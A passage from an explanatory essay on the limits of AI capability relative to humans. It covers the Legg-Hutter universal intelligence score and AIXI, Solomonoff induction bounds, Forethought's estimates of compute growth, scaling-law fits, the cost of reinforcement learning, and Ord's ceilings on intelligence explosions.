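AlphaFold is weaker evidence than Towell suggests. Its success shows only that nobody has found a good enough shorter explanation, not that none exists. Towell also accepts that people unconsciously use patterns too complex to put into words, as when an experienced mechanic senses that an engine is about to fail. The limit of a few items therefore applies to step-by-step reasoning, and people may be able to predict more than they can explain.

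Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory better supports Towell's general point, since it implies that a larger memory made new kinds of thought possible at least once. But people, unlike apes, can use writing to break a problem into steps. The universality view is true only if people can reach every important truth about the world with writing, diagrams and ordinary software, and nobody knows whether they can.

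### Understanding an answer and finding it

Even if the universality view is right, it implies only that people could learn what an AI discovers. They might still be unable to discover it themselves. For example, the number 8,616,460,799 is the product of two primes, 89,681 and 96,079. Anyone can confirm this by hand in a few minutes, but finding the two primes by dividing by each prime in turn, starting from 2, takes about 8,700 divisions, or 18 working days at one division a minute.

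As numbers get larger, the difficulty of factoring grows much faster than the difficulty of multiplying. A patient person could multiply two 300-digit primes in a couple of weeks, but no known method would let ordinary computers recover suitably chosen primes of that size from their product within a human lifetime. In many scientific problems, too, a good answer is probably much easier to check than to find. An AI that searched far better than people could make discoveries that people would never have made, and people could understand each one afterwards.

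People could not keep up with everything a future AI system found, any more than one person can read everything in a language model's training data. Larger teams of readers would help, but each member would know only a small part of the findings.

On this view, a better design can't give an AI a kind of understanding that people can't have. It can still determine how fast the AI learns, how much it knows at once and how soon it finds an answer, and the theory sets no limit on how far ahead of people the AI could get in these respects.

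## The theoretical maximum of intelligence

Unlike Deutsch's theory, a mathematical theory from AI research limits how far an AI could get ahead of people, at least in the quality of its decisions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a score, with a maximum value, that applies to any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program. If people already score close to that maximum, an AI couldn't score much higher.

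### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they describe every task as an exchange of signals. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In chess, the observation could be the position on the board, and the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The score of an agent π is

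Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score.
- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the next action, or the odds of each action, for any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total. They may involve chance.
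- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the "reference machine".

Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. Hardly anyone would choose the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 but continues with 58.

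Suppose E contained only three environments. Two of them have a left and a right button and look identical until the agent presses one. The third is a game of chess, though a real program for chess would be much longer than 10 bits. A chess specialist always wins at chess but never presses a button. A beginner always presses the left button first and loses at chess.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Beginner's reward |
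|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 if the first press is left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pays 1 if the first press is right | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays 1 for a win at chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and the beginner scores 0.25. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to have a very low score.

The best possible agent in this example presses left and wins at chess, scoring 0.251. An agent that knew which environment it was in could score 0.376, but no agent can know that before its first press, and by then it is too late. The maximum is therefore the best score possible for an agent that has to find out which environment it is in.

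The full score has a maximum for the same reason. No environment gives a reward above 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every environment in E as a hypothesis and uses each one's weight as its initial probability. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that would have produced something else. It then works out the expected reward of every course of action and takes the first step of the best one. The score is an average that uses the same weights, so no agent can score higher than one that always maximises expected reward under them.

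This result is partly built into the definition, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from the equations for AIXI. It also doesn't mean AIXI gets the highest reward in every environment. In one of their examples, a man offers you twenty $10 notes one at a time. You get each note if you answer "yes", but he will shoot you if you say "yes" to the thirteenth. An intelligent agent would notice the pattern and die, while a less intelligent one might miss it, answer "no" and survive.

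### Hutter's chess world

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether a maximum level of intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion. He starts with a world in which the only activity is noughts and crosses. Programs can learn the game's optimal strategy by playing against themselves, and no agent can play more intelligently than a program that has learned it. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to follow every line of play to its end and choose the best. No existing computer could do this, so chess programs can keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it.

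Suppose a perfect chess player has an intelligence I of 1. If successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, progress seems to be levelling off. But if one measures intelligence as 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfect play is infinitely far away. Hutter prefers the original scale because he thinks a gain of 0.001 on it is a tiny gain in intelligence wherever it occurs.

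A tiny gain in the score could still have large effects. Hutter suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives or holds power, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He admits that this analogy is weak, but repeated contests provide a better one. A player with a 51 per cent chance of winning each independent round has a negligible advantage in a single round, but about a 98 per cent chance of winning the majority of 10,000 rounds. A small difference in score can also correspond to a large difference in a particular skill. In the example with three environments, learning to play chess perfectly raises the beginner's score only from 0.250 to 0.251.

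The maximum also doesn't limit speed. If two programs choose the same moves but one takes a second and the other a year, they get the same score unless the environment sets a deadline. Hutter concludes that agents at the maximum could differ only in how fast they are and how much information they have. If people were close to the maximum too, they could record a society of superintelligent machines, play the recording in slow motion and understand it.

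He doubts that people are that close but says he can't rule it out. Behaviour that once seemed irrational has often made sense after someone identified the right goal, so people may be better at achieving their goals than they appear. But humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with humans. Legg and Hutter are also unsure where people would score. They expect humans to do well in very simple environments, but point out that much of the brain specialises in signals from human senses, and that this specialisation would be of little use in most other worlds.

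The distance to the maximum can be easier to estimate for a single task. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English text well enough to compress it to about 1 bit per character, while the best programs of the time needed about 1.5. At 1 bit, a reader is on average as uncertain about the next character as if it were one of two equally likely ones. A better predictor could remove at most that one bit, and probably not all of it, because writers don't always choose the expected word. But doing well at predicting text doesn't show that people are close to the maximum at inventing a drug or designing a machine.

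### How much one can learn from given data

The theory is more precise about prediction. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting any sequence of 0s and 1s. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does.

A simplified version of the method, which predicts whichever digit has more weight behind it, shows why the method learns quickly. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence. Its weight is 2^(−1000), and the weights of all programs together start at no more than 1. Each time the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong digit, and those programs drop out. After 1,000 mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−1000), so only the correct program can be left. This version therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence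 never ends.

Solomonoff's own method gives probabilities instead of definite guesses. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state that for a sequence with a k-bit program, the probabilities it gives to the wrong digits add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For 1,000 bits this is

1,000 × 0.693 = 693.

If the sequence involves chance, the method can't predict every digit, but its probabilities approach the true ones. The expected sum of the squared differences is at most k ln √2 plus a constant, or about 347 when k is 1,000 bits, ignoring the constant. Its probabilities can therefore be off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times on average, because each such error adds at least 0.01 to the sum.

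These bounds show how well an ideal learner does, but not whether another learner could do better. One case where this can be worked out is a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses repeated forever. The tosses provide no information about one another, so every method, however well designed, gets about 500 of them wrong on average the first time through. The shortest program for such a sequence is usually slightly over 1,000 bits long, and the simplified method makes at most one mistake per bit. The ideal learner therefore makes at most about twice the unavoidable number of mistakes.

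Faster thinking doesn't supply information that is missing from the data. Hutter similarly suggests that if an agent speeds up while its environment doesn't, it can think longer about each observation, but there may be a limit to how much it can learn from each one.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov add a qualification for cases where only some of the data matter. For example, a program may have to learn to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but the films are extremely complex, and Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of both. They prove separate bounds that depend on the rule alone, provided that the rule doesn't take too long to compute. A simple rule can thus still be learnable in a complicated world, but these bounds are weaker than Solomonoff's because the total of the errors can keep growing forever, though very slowly.

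### A limit on design for given experience

A tape recorder that has already recorded the 1,000 coin tosses can replay them without a mistake, while an ideal learner hearing them for the first time will predict about 500 of them incorrectly. The tape recorder's advantage comes from experience rather than better design, and it disappears once the ideal learner has heard the same recording.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, make the same point about AIXI and language models. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they compare it with an architecture and its training method. A fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI all the data the model was trained on. Without that data, AIXI would have no information about French law or the symptoms of measles, and a modest language model could easily beat it on questions about them. AIXI would still have the higher Legg-Hutter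 score, because most of the weight in the score is on environments other than our world.

The maximum therefore limits how much a mind can gain from a better design when its experience is fixed. This matters most for Yudkowsky's side of the dispute, because it means that improvements in learning from a given set of data must stop at some point, though we can't infer from it whether that will be soon. Language models train on thousands of times as many words as a child hears, so their designs are probably far from the maximum, but we can't tell from this comparison how far the child is from it.

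The theory sets no similar limit on experience, which is the kind of advantage Hanson emphasised. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* suggests that, apart from some extra terms, a learner's remaining errors depend on how much of the environment's complexity its past data have left unexplained. If the data have revealed 900 of 1,000 bits, only about 100 remain to be learned. More experience eventually stops helping in an environment that simple. The real world may be so complex that people and machines never reach that point.

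A fair comparison between AIXI and a newborn's brain would require deciding whether AIXI should also receive the information in the human genome. The mathematics therefore doesn't settle whether inborn knowledge counts as architecture or content.

### An agent that nobody can build

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, so no computer can run AIXI exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern, and they use the definition to develop better tests. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the score into something researchers can estimate.

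*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the score in which distant rewards count for less, and proves that ordinary programs can come as close to the maximum as one likes. A program only needs a table of what AIXI would do in the early rounds, since later rewards hardly affect the score. But even if the environment can send only two signals in each round, there are 2^100, or more than 10^30, possible histories after 100 rounds, and someone would have to know what AIXI would do in each case. The proof therefore gives little indication of how close a machine of realistic size could get, which also depends on the physical limits of computing.

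Genewein and colleagues report that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapid increases in computing power to keep improving steadily. They also argue that training a large model to predict internet text is a rough approximation of Solomonoff's ideal, one that improves with scale. They see this as some reason to think current methods could lead to superintelligence, but the argument isn't conclusive.

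AIXI also can't represent itself or consider a world that contains another AIXI, because its hypotheses include only computable environments and AIXI isn't computable. According to Genewein and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) addresses both problems by extending the theory to allow other universal agents in the environment.

### The choice of reference machine

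The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, just as the length of a text depends on its language. In the example with three environments, the program for chess might be 1 bit long on a different machine, the one for the left-button world 12 bits and the one for the right-button world 13. The chess specialist would then score 0.5 and the beginner about 0.0002, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

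This problem is limited for pure prediction, because a program that translates between two machines has a fixed length, so switching machines adds only a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. They construct a machine that gives a high probability to a world where breaking a chosen rule ends all future reward. AIXI then follows the rule as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. If the task is to predict binary digits and the rule gets only every third one right, AIXI does worse than random guessing. Because AIXI doesn't break the rule, it never learns that doing so wouldn't end its rewards. A pure predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it guesses.

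An AIXI built for one machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another. Any ordinary program, even one that does nothing, also scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

Defenders can reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Making AIXI explore more would free it from bad initial assumptions, but can require actions that, by its own estimates, are probably very harmful or dangerous.

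A maximum still exists despite this objection, since each machine has one. The objection is a bigger problem for Hutter's question about where humans stand, because the answer may depend on the machine. It also shows that good learning and perfect planning aren't enough if an agent's built-in assumptions are bad enough, which supports the idea that design matters.

### Worlds that nobody lives in

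Most environments in E have nothing to do with human life. An agent that excels at simple games with abstract symbols could score higher than one that can cure diseases. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter note that this also answers critics who argue from the "no free lunch" theorem that universal intelligence is impossible, since the theorem assumes equal weights. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could give more weight to tasks that humans care about now or will in the future. They warn that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and that any restriction requires strong assumptions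 about which tasks matter.

With these weights, the average score still has a maximum as long as the weights and rewards are bounded, and an agent that maximises expected reward under them would reach it. But people's distance from the maximum could change considerably. Evolution and education have prepared people for tasks that matter to them, so they would probably be closer to the maximum on those than on random computable tasks. An AI far ahead of people on the original score could therefore have a smaller lead in medicine or engineering, or a larger one if people turned out to be further from the maximum there.

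## How far computing and software could still grow

No computer can run AIXI, so the theoretical maximum is a poor guide to the machines people could build. The capability of real machines depends on how much computing power developers can obtain and how well their software uses it. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much both could still improve, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

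| Source of growth | Calculation | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match the brain's efficiency, plus 4 to 10 to go beyond it | 9 to 15, midpoint 12 |
| Chips | From 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 operations per joule | About 6 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 100 × 3,000 = 300,000 | About 5 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | A further factor of a billion | About 14 |

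The total is 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The estimate leaves out regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought says progress could slow long before it reaches these limits.

### Where the numbers come from

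The software figure starts from the human brain. Forethought puts a person's lifetime learning at 10^24 operations, which is what a brain would perform in about 30 years, or a billion seconds, at 10^15 operations a second. It compares this with a GPT-6 that it projected in March 2025 by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Such a model would take 10^29 operations to train. If each of its operations were as useful as one in a brain, it would need

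10^29 / 10^24 = 10^5

times as many operations as a person to learn. Software that learned as efficiently as a brain would therefore save five orders of magnitude.

Forethought takes the other 4 to 10 from work by Davidson and Houlden on how far software could surpass the brain. People spend only a small part of their time on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. A brain also faces biological constraints that a computer doesn't, and evolution found its design by blind search. Better study material improves what a mind learns and a better algorithm improves its design, so these reasons cover both sources of a capability gap. They are also the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has built a general learner more efficient than a brain.

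The chip figure has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result loses at least eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10^13, so they could improve by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought cites an estimate that present chip technology allows only a 200-fold improvement, or about two of those orders of magnitude.

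Landauer's limit doesn't apply to a computer that never erases anything. Such a "reversible" machine would keep enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards, and could in principle use less energy per operation. Forethought therefore treats six orders of magnitude as a limit only for ordinary computing.

Forethought estimates how far production could grow by asking how much more energy AI chips could use. Data centres consume 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Their share might grow 100-fold, to 10 to 30 per cent. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase, or 5.5 orders of magnitude. The extra factor of a billion in space is also about right, because the Earth intercepts only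 about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

The unrounded figures for chips and for production on Earth add up to 12, not 11. The difference matters little because the range for software alone spans six orders of magnitude.

### Starting from a smaller model

The figure of 10^29 operations for GPT-6 is a projection. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for an actual model was about 5 × 10^26 operations. Some guesses for newer models are higher. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10^27 for a 2026 model that it says is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The table repeats Forethought's calculation with these figures, and with a brain that needs ten times as many operations.

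| Operations to train the model | Operations in a human lifetime | Gap with the brain | Software total | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 (Forethought) | 10^24 | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | 10^24 | 3.1 | 7.1 to 13.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 2.7 | 6.7 to 12.7 | 9.7 |
| 10^29 | 10^25 | 4 | 8 to 14 | 11 |

With the September 2025 figure, the room for better software shrinks by 2.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 200. This estimate assumes the smaller model is already about as capable as a person. If it isn't, developers using the same methods would need more computing to reach human ability, and the gap with the brain would be larger than the table shows.

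The total room for growth above human ability depends less than the software figure does on which model is assumed to match a person. Forethought measures growth in chips and production from 2025, but it measures software growth from a GPT-6 that would take 200 times as much computing as the largest model of 2025. If developers got there with more and better chips, they would use up 2.3 orders of magnitude of hardware growth on the way. The room left above GPT-6 would then be 12 (software) + 11 (hardware) − 2.3 = 20.7 orders of magnitude. If a model of 5 × 10^26 operations were enough to match a person, the room above it would also be 9.7 + 11 = 20.7, because the ceiling depends on the brain's efficiency and on physics, not on the starting model. With a smaller starting model, more of the remaining growth would have to come from hardware.

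Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms at least threefold. Multiplying these rates and rounding down gives growth in effective compute of about tenfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, improving software by 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years. At sixfold, which they report as a more recent estimate, it would take about 15.

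Growth in hardware depends heavily on money. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an older forecast by an institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the supply of chips could allow training runs of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 operations by 2030. The online post *Slowdown After 2028* gives a less optimistic forecast, in which computing for the largest models grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then only 1.4-fold a year because spending can't rise much further. At that rate, the next factor of 2,000 would take 22 years, and the 11 orders of magnitude from chips and production on Earth would take about 75. The gap could therefore grow slowly for decades even if there is a great deal of physical room.

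### What happens to prediction errors

The size of the gap depends not only on the amount of effective compute but also on how much capability that compute produces. The most precise evidence concerns how well language models predict text. Researchers measure this by the loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and zero if it gave it a probability of one.

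In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and found that a simple formula described their average loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. The last two terms are the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large they become.

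In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit using 240 data points recovered from the colours in a published chart. The original constants didn't match these points well. The original team had rounded some constants too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The table compares the two fits for a model the size of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built with 70 billion parameters. At their ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model would have about 1.4 trillion tokens. Computing is roughly proportional to N × D, so multiplying both N and D by a million takes 12 orders of magnitude more computing.

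| | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085 and 0.3658 |
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's size | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss with 10^12 times as much computing | 0.0036 | 0.0011 |
| Reduction | 64-fold | 137-fold |

A trillion times as much computing would therefore remove about 99 per cent of the reducible loss, but total loss would fall only from 1.974 to 1.818 on the newer fit. Training at that scale would also take 1.4 × 10^18 tokens, about 2,000 times the unique text on the indexed web, which Epoch AI estimates at 500 trillion words. Software would therefore have to improve enough to reach the same loss with far less text.

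A projection over 12 orders of magnitude deserves little trust. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of real training results and looked for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then compared the predictions at 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data, an extrapolation of only 2.5 orders of magnitude. Equally good fits disagreed about how much computing a given loss would require by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Some of this disagreement comes from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still disagreed by a factor of 75.

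### Why the floor is not a ceiling on ability

On the newer fit, a perfect model's loss would be 1.82, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens. Intelligence would not necessarily level off at the same point, because much of the irreducible loss probably comes from writers' free choice of words, which no amount of intelligence could fully predict.

The loss floor also changes with the text. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted irreducible loss is about 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of text that a language model wrote. Testing a model on more predictable text lowers its loss without making it more capable.

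Predicting text can require more ability than writing it. For example, a writer who gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves, only has to multiply, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. A system with close to the lowest possible prediction error on all human text would have to do some things that no human author could.

Important abilities may also have little effect on average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and that a better model raises the probability of getting it right from 10 to 90 per cent. Its average loss falls by ln 9 / 100,000, or about 0.00002. That is tiny even compared with Chinchilla's reducible loss, but the difference would matter a great deal to a mathematician. This also means that a model can get very close to the floor and still fail at tasks that rarely appear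 in text, so a low loss doesn't guarantee great ability.

### How much ability a factor of a thousand buys

A rougher way to convert compute into ability is to count generations of models. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute has recently been enough for an improvement as large as one step in the GPT series, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude would bring four more steps, and 23 would bring almost eight. Nobody knows what the eighth step would look like, or whether later steps would be as useful as earlier ones.

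*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase might produce 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In the analysis's example, 30,000 AI researchers at the level of a top human expert become 30 million, and each surpasses the top expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. The analysis calls its model "extremely basic" and advises against putting much faith in the specific numbers.

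If the same pattern held for another million-fold increase, there would be a million times as many copies as at the start, thinking 16 times as fast, and their lead over the top expert might be six times the gap between top and median. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would add only the same amount of ability, while the number of copies would grow enormously. A huge increase in effective compute could therefore produce a moderate gap in quality but a very large gap in output.

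More computing can also make existing abilities cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold annual fall, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Even if the best AI never improved, almost anyone could then afford to use an AI that outperforms people by just as much.

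### The cost of reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have relied more on two other uses of computing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can also let a finished model think for longer before it answers, which uses more computing per answer. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using charts OpenAI had published for its o1 and o3 models.

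On AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, 100 times as much thinking raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 per cent. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much of it. Ord found a similar slope for o3.

Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match one step in the GPT series. For each step, developers had used about 100 times as much computing in basic training on text, and two earlier studies suggest that this improves a model about as much as letting it think 1,000 times as long. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking does for the same gain, so developers would have to increase it a millionfold. Ord thought in November 2025 that they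 had already made one such increase at little expense, because they had started with so little reinforcement learning. To repeat it for a model like xAI's Grok 4, a company would need a million data centres with 200,000 processors each, and five years of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by letting models use longer chains of thought, but disputes the numbers. OpenAI's original chart had few points and didn't show how much computing was used. Better algorithms can also change the slope, and in one experiment that used much less computing, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as a standard one. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, solving about 27 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems took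 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December.

In the online discussion *How well does RL scale?*, readers of Ord's essay also objected that reinforcement learning might raise the level at which extra thinking stops helping, which extra thinking alone can't do. Ord agreed that it made longer thinking useful, but said his main concern was that users would have to pay for the thinking every time. Another reader expected reinforcement learning's disadvantage to shrink as developers improved their training tasks. He guessed that it would have to be scaled up by 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as basic training for the same gain, rather than the three times as many that Ord's figures imply. Matching a 100-fold increase in basic training would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, instead of a million times as much.

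The qualitative claim is more certain than the factor of a million, which combines two uncertain conversions. Later results also make an early end to progress look unlikely. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But they say such work is possible only at "steep financial and compute costs", which fits Ord's point about paying for longer thinking.

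Reinforcement learning may have its own ceilings. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the success rate R after an amount of computing C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing that gives half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 80 per cent and B = 1, it reaches 50 per cent at C_mid, 74.5 per cent with ten times that much computing and 79.4 per cent with a hundred times as much. A further millionfold increase would add less than 0.6 percentage points.

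In these experiments, some training methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings. A model that has plateaued may therefore still improve with a different method. Plateaus are also hard to predict. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports good predictions from early training, but in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), forecasts were highly reliable only up to twice the computing already used, and only for mathematics and for average scores. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more.

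### Six ceilings

Even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that is better than people at everything. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that much recent progress relies on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. On tasks without a clear way to rate answers, performance could level off however much computing is available. He distinguishes six kinds of ceiling, which the table compares with Forethought's estimate.

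| Ceiling | Why progress could stop there | Place in Forethought's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner has to do experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict some chaotic systems | None: effective compute could keep growing after it stopped being useful |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow | The 14 orders of magnitude for production with all solar energy |
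| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far from the physical limit | About 2 of the 6 orders of magnitude for chips |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the same computing | Somewhere within the 12 for software |
| Training data | There is little data on some skills, especially those that people can't put into words | Not separate: the software figure assumes better data |
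| Earlier limits | The first systems to improve themselves may be unable to go any further | None |

The lowest ceiling that applies determines where progress stops. For example, if developers never got beyond current types of chip, the total growth possible with energy captured on Earth would fall from 23 orders of magnitude to 19. If they also never found anything better than neural networks, the total could be much lower, but nobody knows by how much. These ceilings need not be permanent, because a new type of chip or algorithm would remove them. Two projects that started with different methods could also plateau at different levels, which would make design decisive in the way Yudkowsky expects.

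### Limits on the speed of growth

Ord treats limits on how fast AI can improve separately from limits on how far. The important quantity is what he calls the generation time, which is how long it takes one AI system to produce the next improvement. In a model that he takes from Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time is

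2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

however many doublings there are. Speed would become infinite after four years.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to keep shrinking towards zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Once the generation time stops falling, growth slows to exponential if each cycle still doubles the speed, or to linear if each cycle adds a fixed amount.

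A minimum doubling time would greatly delay growth without lowering the level it eventually reaches. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 40 doublings, which would all happen within four years in Solomonoff's model. They would take nearly 13 years if none could take less than three months, and 41 years if none could take less than a year.

Accelerating growth therefore doesn't show that an AI is heading for the infinite speeds of Solomonoff's model. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, the system's ability would still be finite at every future date. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI takes over more of the research, then continue exponentially at the pace that machines allow, and finally level off as it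 approaches one of the six ceilings.

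## What superhuman programs show about the source of their lead

Programs that already outplay people let researchers test how much of an AI system's lead comes from design and how much from learning, which they can't do with future systems. Researchers change one part of a program, keep the rest the same and measure the difference.

### A Go network with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The search repeatedly follows promising moves to a new position, gets the network's estimate for it, and updates the scores of the moves that led there. The program then plays the move that the search tried most often.

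The network starts with random weights and learns from games the program plays against itself, using a search of 1,600 simulations to choose each move. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner and to match the search's choices, which are usually better than the moves the network would choose alone. The improved network then makes the search stronger in the next round of games.

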